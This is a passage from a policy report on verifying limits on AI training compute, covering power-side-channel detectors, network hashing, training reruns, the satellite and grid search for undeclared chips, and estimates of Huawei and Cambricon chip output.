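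All of this depends on honest readings, which is the bigger problem for in-house chips. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't alter the sensor values or replace them on the way to the verifier, and the tamper-resistant hardware they list still has to be built. Google writes the firmware for its TPUs and could make them report anything. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores an alternative for when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer controlling it. The verifier measures how long certain calculations and memory operations take, since they slow down when other work competes for the chip. The timings can show that a GPU is busy, but these tests still have to run on the operator's hardware.

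### Measuring power from outside

A sensor clamped around a power cable measures current without relying on the company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put one on the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models their program hadn't seen.

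Training is recognizable mainly by the weight update at the end of each step, when memory speed limits the chip and its power draw briefly drops. Inference has no such update. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. An improved detector caught at least 99 percent of the training disguised in three of these ways, which it had not encountered before. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule for detecting the weight update.

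Both detectors need examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that needs only examples of permitted work, an approach Scher and Thiergart had suggested. Inspectors record the current while the chip does permitted work, and the monitor later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. On one H200, a monitor built only from recordings of inference and idling detected all 188 short bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

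This suits a hall that does one kind of work. A mixed fleet is much harder, because inspectors have to record every permitted job, and an alarm shows only that the work is undeclared. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. That failure is easy to notice, but with another faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to watch the recordings being made and later run some known training to check that the monitor reacts. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, Firm A's fleet would produce more than 100,000 an hour, though that rate is based on a single false alarm, which is too few for a reliable estimate. A verifier could ignore alarms that don't affect many chips at once, but nobody has tested such a rule on a real cluster.

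Metering a whole building would be cheaper. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait while they exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, two meter readings a second were enough. The detector recognized at least 96 percent of five-minute stretches of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 percent of stretches without training. The best disguise they found, making the rhythm irregular, escaped detection for a full day in 13 percent of runs, but in small experiments it required 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

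These results come from simulated data centers in which the main job used 90 percent of the AI power. Firm A's secret run would use a quarter of the chips at one site, or a twentieth of the chips in every building if spread out. Its signal would be much weaker relative to the other work, so the meters would have to go on individual rows or racks. Some permitted work, including bulk testing of finished models, also has a regular rhythm. Temperature sensors would add little. They can show which racks are busy, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, but heat builds up and fades too slowly for them to track a one-second cycle.

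| Experiment | Hardware | Main result | Weakest result against unfamiliar disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% detected, or 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | One Nvidia H200 | All 188 hidden bursts detected | 99.9% detected, but without the disguise that worked best in the other two experiments |
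| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | 96% of five-minute stretches detected | 87% of runs detected within a day |

None of these experiments used chips from an in-house fleet, such as TPUs, Trainiums or Ascends. Rahman and Tajdari's detector was over 99 percent accurate on a new GPU model when it was trained on data from the other eight. When it was trained on data from just one consumer GPU, its accuracy on data center chips often fell below 50 percent. A detector trained on data from Nvidia chips might therefore fail on a TPU, and the verifier would need Google's help to collect new examples.

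Power readings might also show how much work the chips did, whatever kind it was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the energy a chip uses:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The verifier knows only the total energy and the number of declared operations. On Nvidia's A100, each declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending partly on the numbers involved, and a hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51. A company could therefore do its declared work at the low end of that range and use the energy saved for hidden operations. The verifier would have to accept the total as honest, because the declared work alone could have used that much. In the worst case, the hidden work could amount to 1.16 times the chip's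 full 16-bit capacity. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 times that capacity.

If the verifier also reruns the declared work, knows the chips' clock speed and makes some assumptions about the hidden work, the bound falls to 5.9 percent. Kimpson and colleagues note that no method for confirming the clock speed is ready. Even in this best case, the bound would be too loose to rule out Firm A's secret run. Over 90 days, 5.9 percent of the fleet's peak capacity is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, almost three times the size of that run.

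Power sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered a neural network's design, and even its weights, from physical signals. Firm A would want the verifier to use slow meters that record only what the check requires, or to analyze the recordings on a sealed machine that reports only alarms.

### Sampling network traffic

A secret model is of little use if it can't leave the chips that trained it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data center without showing it to the verifier. A device on each outside link computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes. The company keeps the data and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the company must supply the matching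 data to a secure facility, which checks that data against the declared work. A splitter on the optical link to the verifier also sends the company a copy of the signal, so the company can confirm that only hashes are going out.

Random checks of records work like random checks of racks. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. But a finished model could be a much smaller share of the traffic. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, while one of Firm A's 10 Tbit/s lines can carry 108,000 terabytes a day. If every record covered the same amount of traffic, the verifier would need about 160,000 checks of that day's records for a 95 percent chance of finding part of the model. It would need fewer if it targeted large transfers instead of sampling purely at random.

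Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. Their design assumes that most of the traffic is conversations with a language model, and they acknowledge that the device can't directly stop secret work that stays inside the building. Firm A could train a model and use it at the same site. If it sold the model's answers to customers, those answers would pass through the device, and a sampled answer wouldn't match any declared model. If only the firm's own researchers used the model on site, its answers wouldn't pass through the device.

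Taps on the links between chips would detect the training itself. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest taps to need redesigned hardware next to each chip. In-house fleets are harder still to tap because Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own links, so the verifier would need a different tap for each company, built with that company's help.

### Rerunning declared work

The most direct way to check a log entry is to repeat the job. Scher and Thiergart describe how this could work for a training run. The company saves its code, its data and copies of the model at regular intervals. The verifier picks an interval, loads the copy from its start on a trusted machine, runs the declared data through it and compares the result with the next copy. If they match, the chips very probably did the declared work during that interval.

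The verifier then adds up all the chip time it has confirmed, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Firm A passes if the unconfirmed remainder is too small for a violation. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a third of the fleet's work could stay unconfirmed for 90 days. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, Firm A would have to account for 99.97 percent of the work. Even a complete log might not achieve that, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. They can therefore perform more operations than a job requires, and a company could try to hide other work in the difference.

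Rerunning also requires a company to give the trusted machine its most sensitive information, the model and the code, although the machine can report just "match" or "no match". Both sides have to believe that the machine leaks nothing, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. For search and advertising, it would also need people's queries and personal data, which privacy law may prevent the company from sharing. In-house chips make the trusted machine harder to build. Different chips round numbers differently, so an exact match requires the same model of chip. A cluster for checking Google's work would have to contain TPUs, which Google designs.

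### Limiting links and separating halls

Scher and Thiergart see more near-term promise in restricting what chips can do. They favor limiting the links out of a fixed group of chips, so that the group can send out text but not the updates of a large training run. Such limits reveal almost nothing about the company's models, and existing network equipment can enforce them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses building into the hardware either such fixed groups or an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, caps in the chips themselves would probably need years of research and chipmakers' cooperation, but would last longer.

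The same paper concedes that Google DeepMind's research on distributed training weakens the case for link limits. A limit that would have stopped a training run in 2023 may only slow one today, so an agreement would have to let inspectors tighten the limits over time. Tight limits also hurt permitted work. A company with a large video service, for example, would have to exempt many of its chips or move the service elsewhere.

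The bluntest solution is to keep training and other uses at separate sites. Firm A could declare one of its five sites as its training site and serve customers from the other four under link limits. Inspectors would concentrate reruns at the training site. Each hall at the serving sites would have a short list of permitted jobs, and a monitor like Kimpson's works best under that condition.

Firm A could no longer move chips freely between uses. Suppose the 800,000 serving chips had no customers for a quarter of the day on average. That idle time would equal the full-time work of 200,000 chips, as many as a whole site holds, which cost Firm A $1.2 billion. The loss could be smaller if inspectors let idle chips do other declared work that the inspectors can recognize. Some companies already make chips that are better at inference than training, but Scher and Thiergart think buyers could probably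 adapt at least some of these chips for training. They estimate that a chip truly unsuited to training might take one to four years to develop.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these methods work best when training and serving look different, but reinforcement learning makes them look more alike. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, which might be proofs or pieces of code. A program or another model scores them, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is ordinary inference, which can take most of the computation and can run on different chips from those that adjust the weights.

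Suppose Firm A's secret run is of this kind and 80 percent of the work is writing answers. Then 40,000 of the 50,000 chips only run a model, as they would for a chatbot. These chips never update the weights, so they don't produce the dip in power that Gargiulo and Kulp look for. Rahman and Tajdari's argument that training can't hide its energy use doesn't apply to them either, because it relies on learning from a text taking about three times as much computation as reading it, and these chips do no learning. The 10,000 chips that adjust the weights would still look like training, but they account for only about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The other 1.2 × 10^26 would look like ordinary use by customers. None of the experiments described above lists reinforcement learning with separate answering chips among its workloads.

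Putting training and serving in separate halls doesn't solve the problem either. The serving sites could write answers and send them to the training site as text, which fits through a narrow connection. Traffic in the other direction is easier to notice, because the serving chips need new weights after each round of learning. At a link speed suited to chips that exchange only text, a trillion-parameter model takes almost six days to arrive. Limiting link speed would therefore slow this kind of training considerably, unless the company found a way to send much smaller updates. Inspectors could also watch for chips that receive new weights unusually often, because a company would normally have little reason to replace a chatbot's model several times a day.

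Where the answers go is another clue. A chatbot's answers go to customers, while training answers go to a scoring program and then to the training chips. But companies also generate huge amounts of text for their own use, such as when they test models or let AI agents write software. A rerun can confirm that a declared model wrote a given answer, but not whether somebody later trained on it. To find that out, inspectors would have to check the data entering the training site and trace a sample back to the chips that produced it.

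An agreement also has to define which computation counts toward a training limit. If only the computation that adjusts weights counted, Firm A could leave out four-fifths of this run without hiding anything. It would be better to also count the computation used to generate answers for training, even when the chips are at another site or belong to another company. Ansari expects the boundary between training and inference to become less reliable as models gain more ability from computation during use, and finds that researchers have no comprehensive plan for regulating inference. If a model can become dangerous just by thinking longer about each problem, verifiers will no longer be able to use that boundary to decide which chips to worry about.

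### Verifying use or switching chips off

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified and conclude that all six layers could eventually work. But they expect cheaters to be able to get around the chip, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimate that in under two years engineers could design and test a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip in a tamper-proof box. Building the same functions into new chips could take three to five years. These estimates may be too short for in-house fleets, because the box has to fit each company's boards and its designers will need unpublished specifications.

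The treaty draft doesn't depend on this research succeeding, because any chips that inspectors can't verify would stay off. Inspectors can easily confirm with a power meter that a chip is off, without learning any secrets. But Scher and Thiergart consider a general shutdown undesirable except in emergencies or as a temporary step, because AI may be supporting critical services and a large part of the economy.

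Experiments since 2024 have somewhat strengthened the case for verification. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart feared that a state could make training look like inference by slowing it by only 20 percent. The disguises that researchers have tested since then added more overhead than that, and better detectors still caught many of them. But a determined government could accept the overhead. Even if a disguise required 93 percent more computation, Firm A's 90-day run would take less than six months on the same chips.

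How much has to be switched off depends largely on the training limit. At 10^27 FLOP, the secret run would have to occupy a third of Firm A's fleet for three months, and a combination of logs, power meters, staff interviews and occasional reruns would probably expose it. At 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would be looking for 320 chips among a million, and no method tested so far could find them reliably in a mixed fleet. An agreement with such a low limit would have to begin with separate halls, low-bandwidth links and some racks switched off. Companies would then have a strong reason to help develop better checks, because each hall that inspectors learned to verify could return to mixed use.

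## Searching for chips that were never declared

To find a hall that Firm A left out of its declaration, inspectors need evidence from outside the firm. If Firm A had bought its chips, the seller's records would show a delivery with no matching entry in the declaration, and rival buyers might have noticed a large order going elsewhere. But Firm A makes its own chips, and no outside buyer is waiting for them. It could also put undeclared chips in one of the 25 buildings that already house its accelerators, where another truckload would look like an ordinary delivery.

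### Known owners, unknown addresses

Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its catalog of sites covered only 15 percent of the total, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Outsiders therefore did not know where most of the chips were.

The 15 percent figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites with 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. It is a share of computing power, not chips. The catalog now has 99 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates its coverage at 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

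The ownership figure means less for in-house chips than for others because Epoch AI simply assigns TPUs to Google and Trainiums to Amazon, according to its *Methodology* for the ownership data. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay untraced, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate was too high, and an equally large error in the other direction would leave another million real chips out of the data.

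### What satellites can find

Large data centers are conspicuous because they must shed heat. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which 43 percent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

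Koopmanschap and Barten base their test of the 10-megawatt limit on a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16.

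Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the limit rests on a single open study, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also warn that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Analysts can also recognize a data center in a satellite image more easily than they can work out where to look for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) recommends satellite images for following construction at known sites, but not for finding unknown ones.

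When a company reuses its building designs, its data centers can be easier to find. After news reports placed Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found them by looking for buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. But the standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. One such building could hold more chips than Firm A is missing.

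### What electricity records add

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates how small a group of chips American utilities could find. Sixteen H100s, the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 households. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so a utility couldn't identify the chips by the size of their load.

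Undeclared chips might be detectable by their steady use of power. Most businesses close at night, and their average load is about half their peak, while chips training AI models run around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. The 796 buildings aren't a representative sample, but a model of the national building stock puts the number to visit at fewer than ten.

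Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They argue that a constant load of 100 kilowatts would blend in with millions of commercial customers, such as those with large refrigerators or telephone equipment. But Parshall measured commercial loads and found that few were close to constant. For chips on their own meter, Parshall's evidence is stronger.

Utilities have already searched for loads this small. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from about 9,000 devices across its network to find where the power was going, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts.

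Chips that share a meter with a much larger customer are harder to find. Parshall concludes that grid data can't reveal them directly and that inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many scenarios this would take about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the US workplace safety agency conducts. Fewer sites could hide a larger group of chips. Parshall counts about fifty American industrial sites that use enough power to mask 20,000 H100s, which would draw about 32 megawatts.

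That count leaves out data centers because Parshall assumes that an agreement would already cover them. But data centers are where an in-house fleet's undeclared chips would most likely be. The analysis also leaves out power generated off the grid.

### Permits, suppliers and staff

American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators. The permits list the number and size of the generators, and the applications may include blueprints and the owner's name. Comparing permits with photographs can reveal that a known site has more power equipment than its permits allow. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, the Federation of American Scientists reports. Because chips are indoors, photographs would show only the equipment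 that powers and cools them.

Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of other data center components for their records. These records are especially useful for in-house fleets, because a company that designs its own chips usually still buys its chillers and transformers from other companies. An order for 10 megawatts of cooling that matches no declared data hall would be a good reason for inspectors to visit.

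The most direct evidence may come from staff, since somebody has to unload, install and repair the chips. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production, and note that both have strong precedents. Employees need a confidential way to reach inspectors and protection from dismissal or prosecution. Domestic law can protect them from a company, but if the government itself is hiding the chips, they may need refuge abroad. Small sites have fewer employees and therefore fewer potential witnesses.

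| Method | Most useful for | What the host country must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | The same outdoor equipment in finer detail | Flights over the area |
| Electricity records | Constant loads on their own meter | Access to utilities' data |
| Permits | Generators, planned buildings and owners | Access, where permits aren't public |
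| Suppliers' records | Cooling and power equipment | Access to domestic suppliers' order books |
| Interviews | Questions about a particular site or delivery | Private meetings with staff |
| Whistleblowers | Sites that inspectors don't suspect | Legal protection, or at least freedom to leave |
| Vibration and noise sensors | Confirming a suspected underground site | Sensors near the site |

A government that is hiding chips can refuse everything in the last column or tamper with the records it hands over. The main sources it can't block are satellites, and informants who have already left the country. Koopmanschap and Barten review eight proposals, of which those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no method for finding hidden sites.

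### Spare capacity at a declared site

A verifier can also check whether a declared site is too big for its declared chips. Suppose each of Firm A's chips needs 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and network. A site with 200,000 chips then needs 200 megawatts for its computers, plus power for cooling.

The best clue visible from outside is the cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts and measures the fans in satellite images, estimates how much heat the equipment can remove, and uses that to estimate how much power the computers can draw. Its estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling for one Google building in Omaha almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but larger errors are possible. It got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin when it mistook the type of cooling.

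Even the exact power capacity doesn't determine the number of chips, because some chips do far more computation per watt than others. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that the site Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240. These estimates depend partly on its assumptions about which chips each company installed.

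The ratio can also change at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google has 199,000 H100-equivalents there on 237 megawatts, or 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. At the 2028 ratio, 237 megawatts would power about 540,000 H100-equivalents, so a verifier who knew only the site's power could not tell whether it held that many or 199,000. The problem is worse for a company that keeps all its chips, because it doesn't have to publish how much power they use.

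The table shows how many extra chips one of Firm A's sites could hold and still appear consistent with its declared 200,000. Each row accounts for only one source of uncertainty.

| What the verifier relies on | Uncertainty | Extra chips it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | Power could be 1.4 times the estimate | 80,000 |
| Known power capacity, unknown chip efficiency | Up to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt | 48,000 |
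| Average power use | Normally 60 to 80 percent of capacity | 40,000 |
| Meters on the main supply and on all declared equipment | About 0.5 percent | 1,000 |

Any of the first three would easily hide 10,000 chips. Floor area is no more useful for finding them. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten assume, they need about 2,000 square meters, 5 percent of the space for the declared chips. A hall that Firm A said it was keeping for next year's racks could be large enough.

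The last row is much more precise because the verifier doesn't have to guess how much power the declared chips should use. Inspectors measure all the electricity entering the site, subtract what the declared halls and the cooling plant use, and check whether any is unaccounted for. Parshall suggests combining grid data with monitoring inside declared sites in this way, but leaves the details to future work. On the Caltech campus, two electricity meters, one on each side of a transformer, agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load, much better than their rated accuracy of 0.5 percent. Firm A's 10,000 chips would draw 10 megawatts, ten times the error in the table. The host would have to let inspectors meter every hall and any generators on the site. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking that data centers have no hidden rooms. With both measures, a declared site would be a worse place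 to hide chips than an ordinary building elsewhere.

### Firm A's 10,000 missing chips

Firm A's packager shipped 10,000 more accelerators than the firm can account for. If they were all running in one undeclared building, they would draw about 10 megawatts, which is at the limit of what satellites can reliably find. If they were spread across several smaller buildings, satellites would probably miss them, although electricity records might reveal them. If they were in storage, neither method would find them.

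Better chips will make the search harder. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need only 4.4 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. Under an agreement that relied on satellites, each new generation of chips would therefore make it possible to hide a more powerful cluster.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, thinks a competent Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate appears in a comment on its post *Additional research for Plan A*, and the group stresses that it is very unsure of its modeling. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the range is 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents,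 and even the low end is twice Firm A's gap.

Inspectors therefore have to rely mostly on production records. They can count chips at a few factories, while a search for hidden ones may cover thousands of buildings, some of them in places the host won't open. If inspectors have the packager's list of serial numbers, Firm A can't simply deny that the missing chips existed and has to produce them or prove that it destroyed them.

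Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments that track all new chip production need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because no new ones can reach hidden sites afterwards. That search would still be difficult, because it would have to cover years of chips made before any registry existed. Where old foundry and memory records are missing or false, inspectors would have to fall back on satellites, electricity data and informants.

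## How visible Huawei's and Alibaba's fleets are beside those of US companies

Google and Amazon buy from outside suppliers, several of which publish accounts, so a verifier can compare what different firms report about the same chips. Evidence about the Chinese fleets comes from other sources. Huawei publishes no count of its Ascend chips and, according to analysts, wants to own every step of their production. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong and plans to list its chip unit, T-Head, separately.

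Foreign sellers' invoices are the easiest records to check, but they cover a shrinking share of the Chinese market. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that foreign chips will have 21 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34 percent in 2025 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market as Nvidia slips*). It expects Chinese chip suppliers to have 56 percent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to have the other 23 percent.

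### Huawei's factories and memory

TrendForce counts Huawei as a supplier, so its market share figures don't show how many Ascend chips Huawei keeps for its own data centers. Huawei isn't listed on any stock exchange, so it has never had to write a prospectus for stock investors.

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC, China's leading foundry, made all of Huawei's high-volume chips that weren't coming from TSMC. They also believe Huawei owns and runs a network of new factories staffed by its employees. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei also set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign chip-making tools. Some reports suggest that the Huawei-linked factories could soon make more chips than SMIC.

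A company that owned the foundry, the packager and the memory maker could make their figures match, which would weaken the material balance. Inspectors would then need their own cameras and counts inside the factories. They would first have to find those factories, many of which belong to shell companies, according to Patel and colleagues.

Huawei's memory is even harder to trace. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei ships its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) without naming a source, although no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. Epoch AI has tried to infer the source from the chips' specifications and what each maker could supply. In a picture said to show the Ascend 950PR, for example, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026.

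| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, perhaps from the Chinese memory maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and another Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. If the breakdown is right, half of these chips would contain no HBM, and a verifier who counted only HBM from the three big foreign makers would account for at most a third of the total.

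A forecast by Patel and colleagues shows how large the resulting error can be. They expected Chinese factories to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and concluded that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, mainly because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. An agreement should therefore count every kind of memory used in accelerators.

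Huawei's ties to the Chinese state are partly documented and partly inferred. Huawei says its employees own it through a trade union committee. Critics infer state influence because Chinese trade unions answer to the Communist Party, but this ownership structure doesn't prove that officials run the company. Patel and colleagues report that a state investment fund put $2 billion into the memory maker CXMT and that, during trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both are evidence that the government supports the supply chain Huawei depends on. Patel and colleagues also infer that Beijing has picked Huawei as a "national champion" and that Huawei owns the new factories.

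For a verifier, the location of the suppliers may matter more than who owns them. Beijing has authority over Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, so it could order all three to report the same false number. Washington would find it harder to get TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea to do the same for Google.

### Estimates of Ascend output in 2025

Epoch AI has collected the main estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. The last column of the table converts each estimate to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's average ratings, about 0.35 of an H100 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

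| Estimate | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given | at least 230,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
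| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The highest total is four times the lowest, and the difference in computing power could be almost eightfold. The totals probably differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Many of the 2025 chips contained dies from TSMC, and Patel and colleagues say output would have been much lower without those dies.

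Patel and colleagues reject the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips even as an estimate of SMIC's production alone. They put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Five percent of that capacity over a year would be 27,000 wafers, as many as Firm A ordered. At Firm A's yield, those wafers would supply about a million dies, enough for half a million 910Cs. SMIC's yield may be lower, and this calculation shows only what SMIC could make. But the foreign dies and memory that Huawei had stockpiled were also enough for far more than 200,000 chips, so the department's figure is probably too low as a total.

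Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's estimates differ mostly in their mix of chip models. Their totals are only 15 percent apart, but SemiAnalysis assumes a larger share of 910Cs, which have two dies each, while the 910B has one. Its estimate therefore requires about 40 percent more dies and implies about 40 percent more computing power.

The last two rows agree closely because Epoch AI chose a figure near SemiAnalysis's, so the agreement does not confirm either estimate. Epoch AI did this because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail, while press reports of the other estimates did not explain how they were calculated. SemiAnalysis's figure was a forecast, published with almost four months of the year left.

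Cambricon, a much smaller chip designer listed in Shanghai, publishes production and sales figures of the kind missing for Huawei. According to its 2025 annual report, it made 127,673 units and sold 117,436. Chinese securities rules require listed companies that mainly sell goods to report these quantities. A verifier could begin a material balance from these two figures alone, because the other 10,237 units should be in stock or in use at Cambricon.

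Cambricon's sales figures cover small chips for other devices as well as data center accelerators. Epoch AI used each division's revenue to estimate that about 7,200 of the units sold were small chips, leaving about 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main accelerator. Even if that adjustment were off by half, the total would change by only 3 percent.

The figures for 2024 are less clear. From the growth rates in the report, Epoch AI calculated that Cambricon made about 25,000 units that year and sold about 39,000. It assumes that the extra 14,000 were small chips, although Cambricon could also have sold some accelerators from stock. Reports that about 25,000 Siyuan 590s shipped in 2024 support that assumption. SMIC makes Cambricon's chips, so its wafer records could settle the question.

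### The satellite evidence at Horinger

One of Huawei's own sites, in Inner Mongolia, is unusually well documented. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing. Its computing power equals about 11 percent of the total for all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2024 and 2025.

Huawei began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Two later got enough cooling equipment for AI chips, and Epoch AI left out the third. Epoch AI then looked for signs that each building was running. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave colored streaks in the picture. Streaks on the cooling towers of Building 1 showed that it was running in June 2025.

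Building 4 had cooling towers by March 2026, but Epoch AI didn't count it yet because a crane was still over it and there was no water vapor above the towers. By May the crane had gone, the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Building 5 was running by August, which brought the total to 170 megawatts.

As at other sites, Epoch AI estimates the site's power capacity from its cooling equipment. To convert power into computing capacity, it assumes a mix of 910B and 910C chips, based on company statements and on which chips were available. It also assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, which is the reported rate for the whole Horinger development area. If Huawei's own racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

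The local government announced that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers and expects the building to bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December. Chinese local governments like to announce big projects, so their notices may partly make up for the lack of American-style generator permits, but officials who wanted to hide a site would not announce it.

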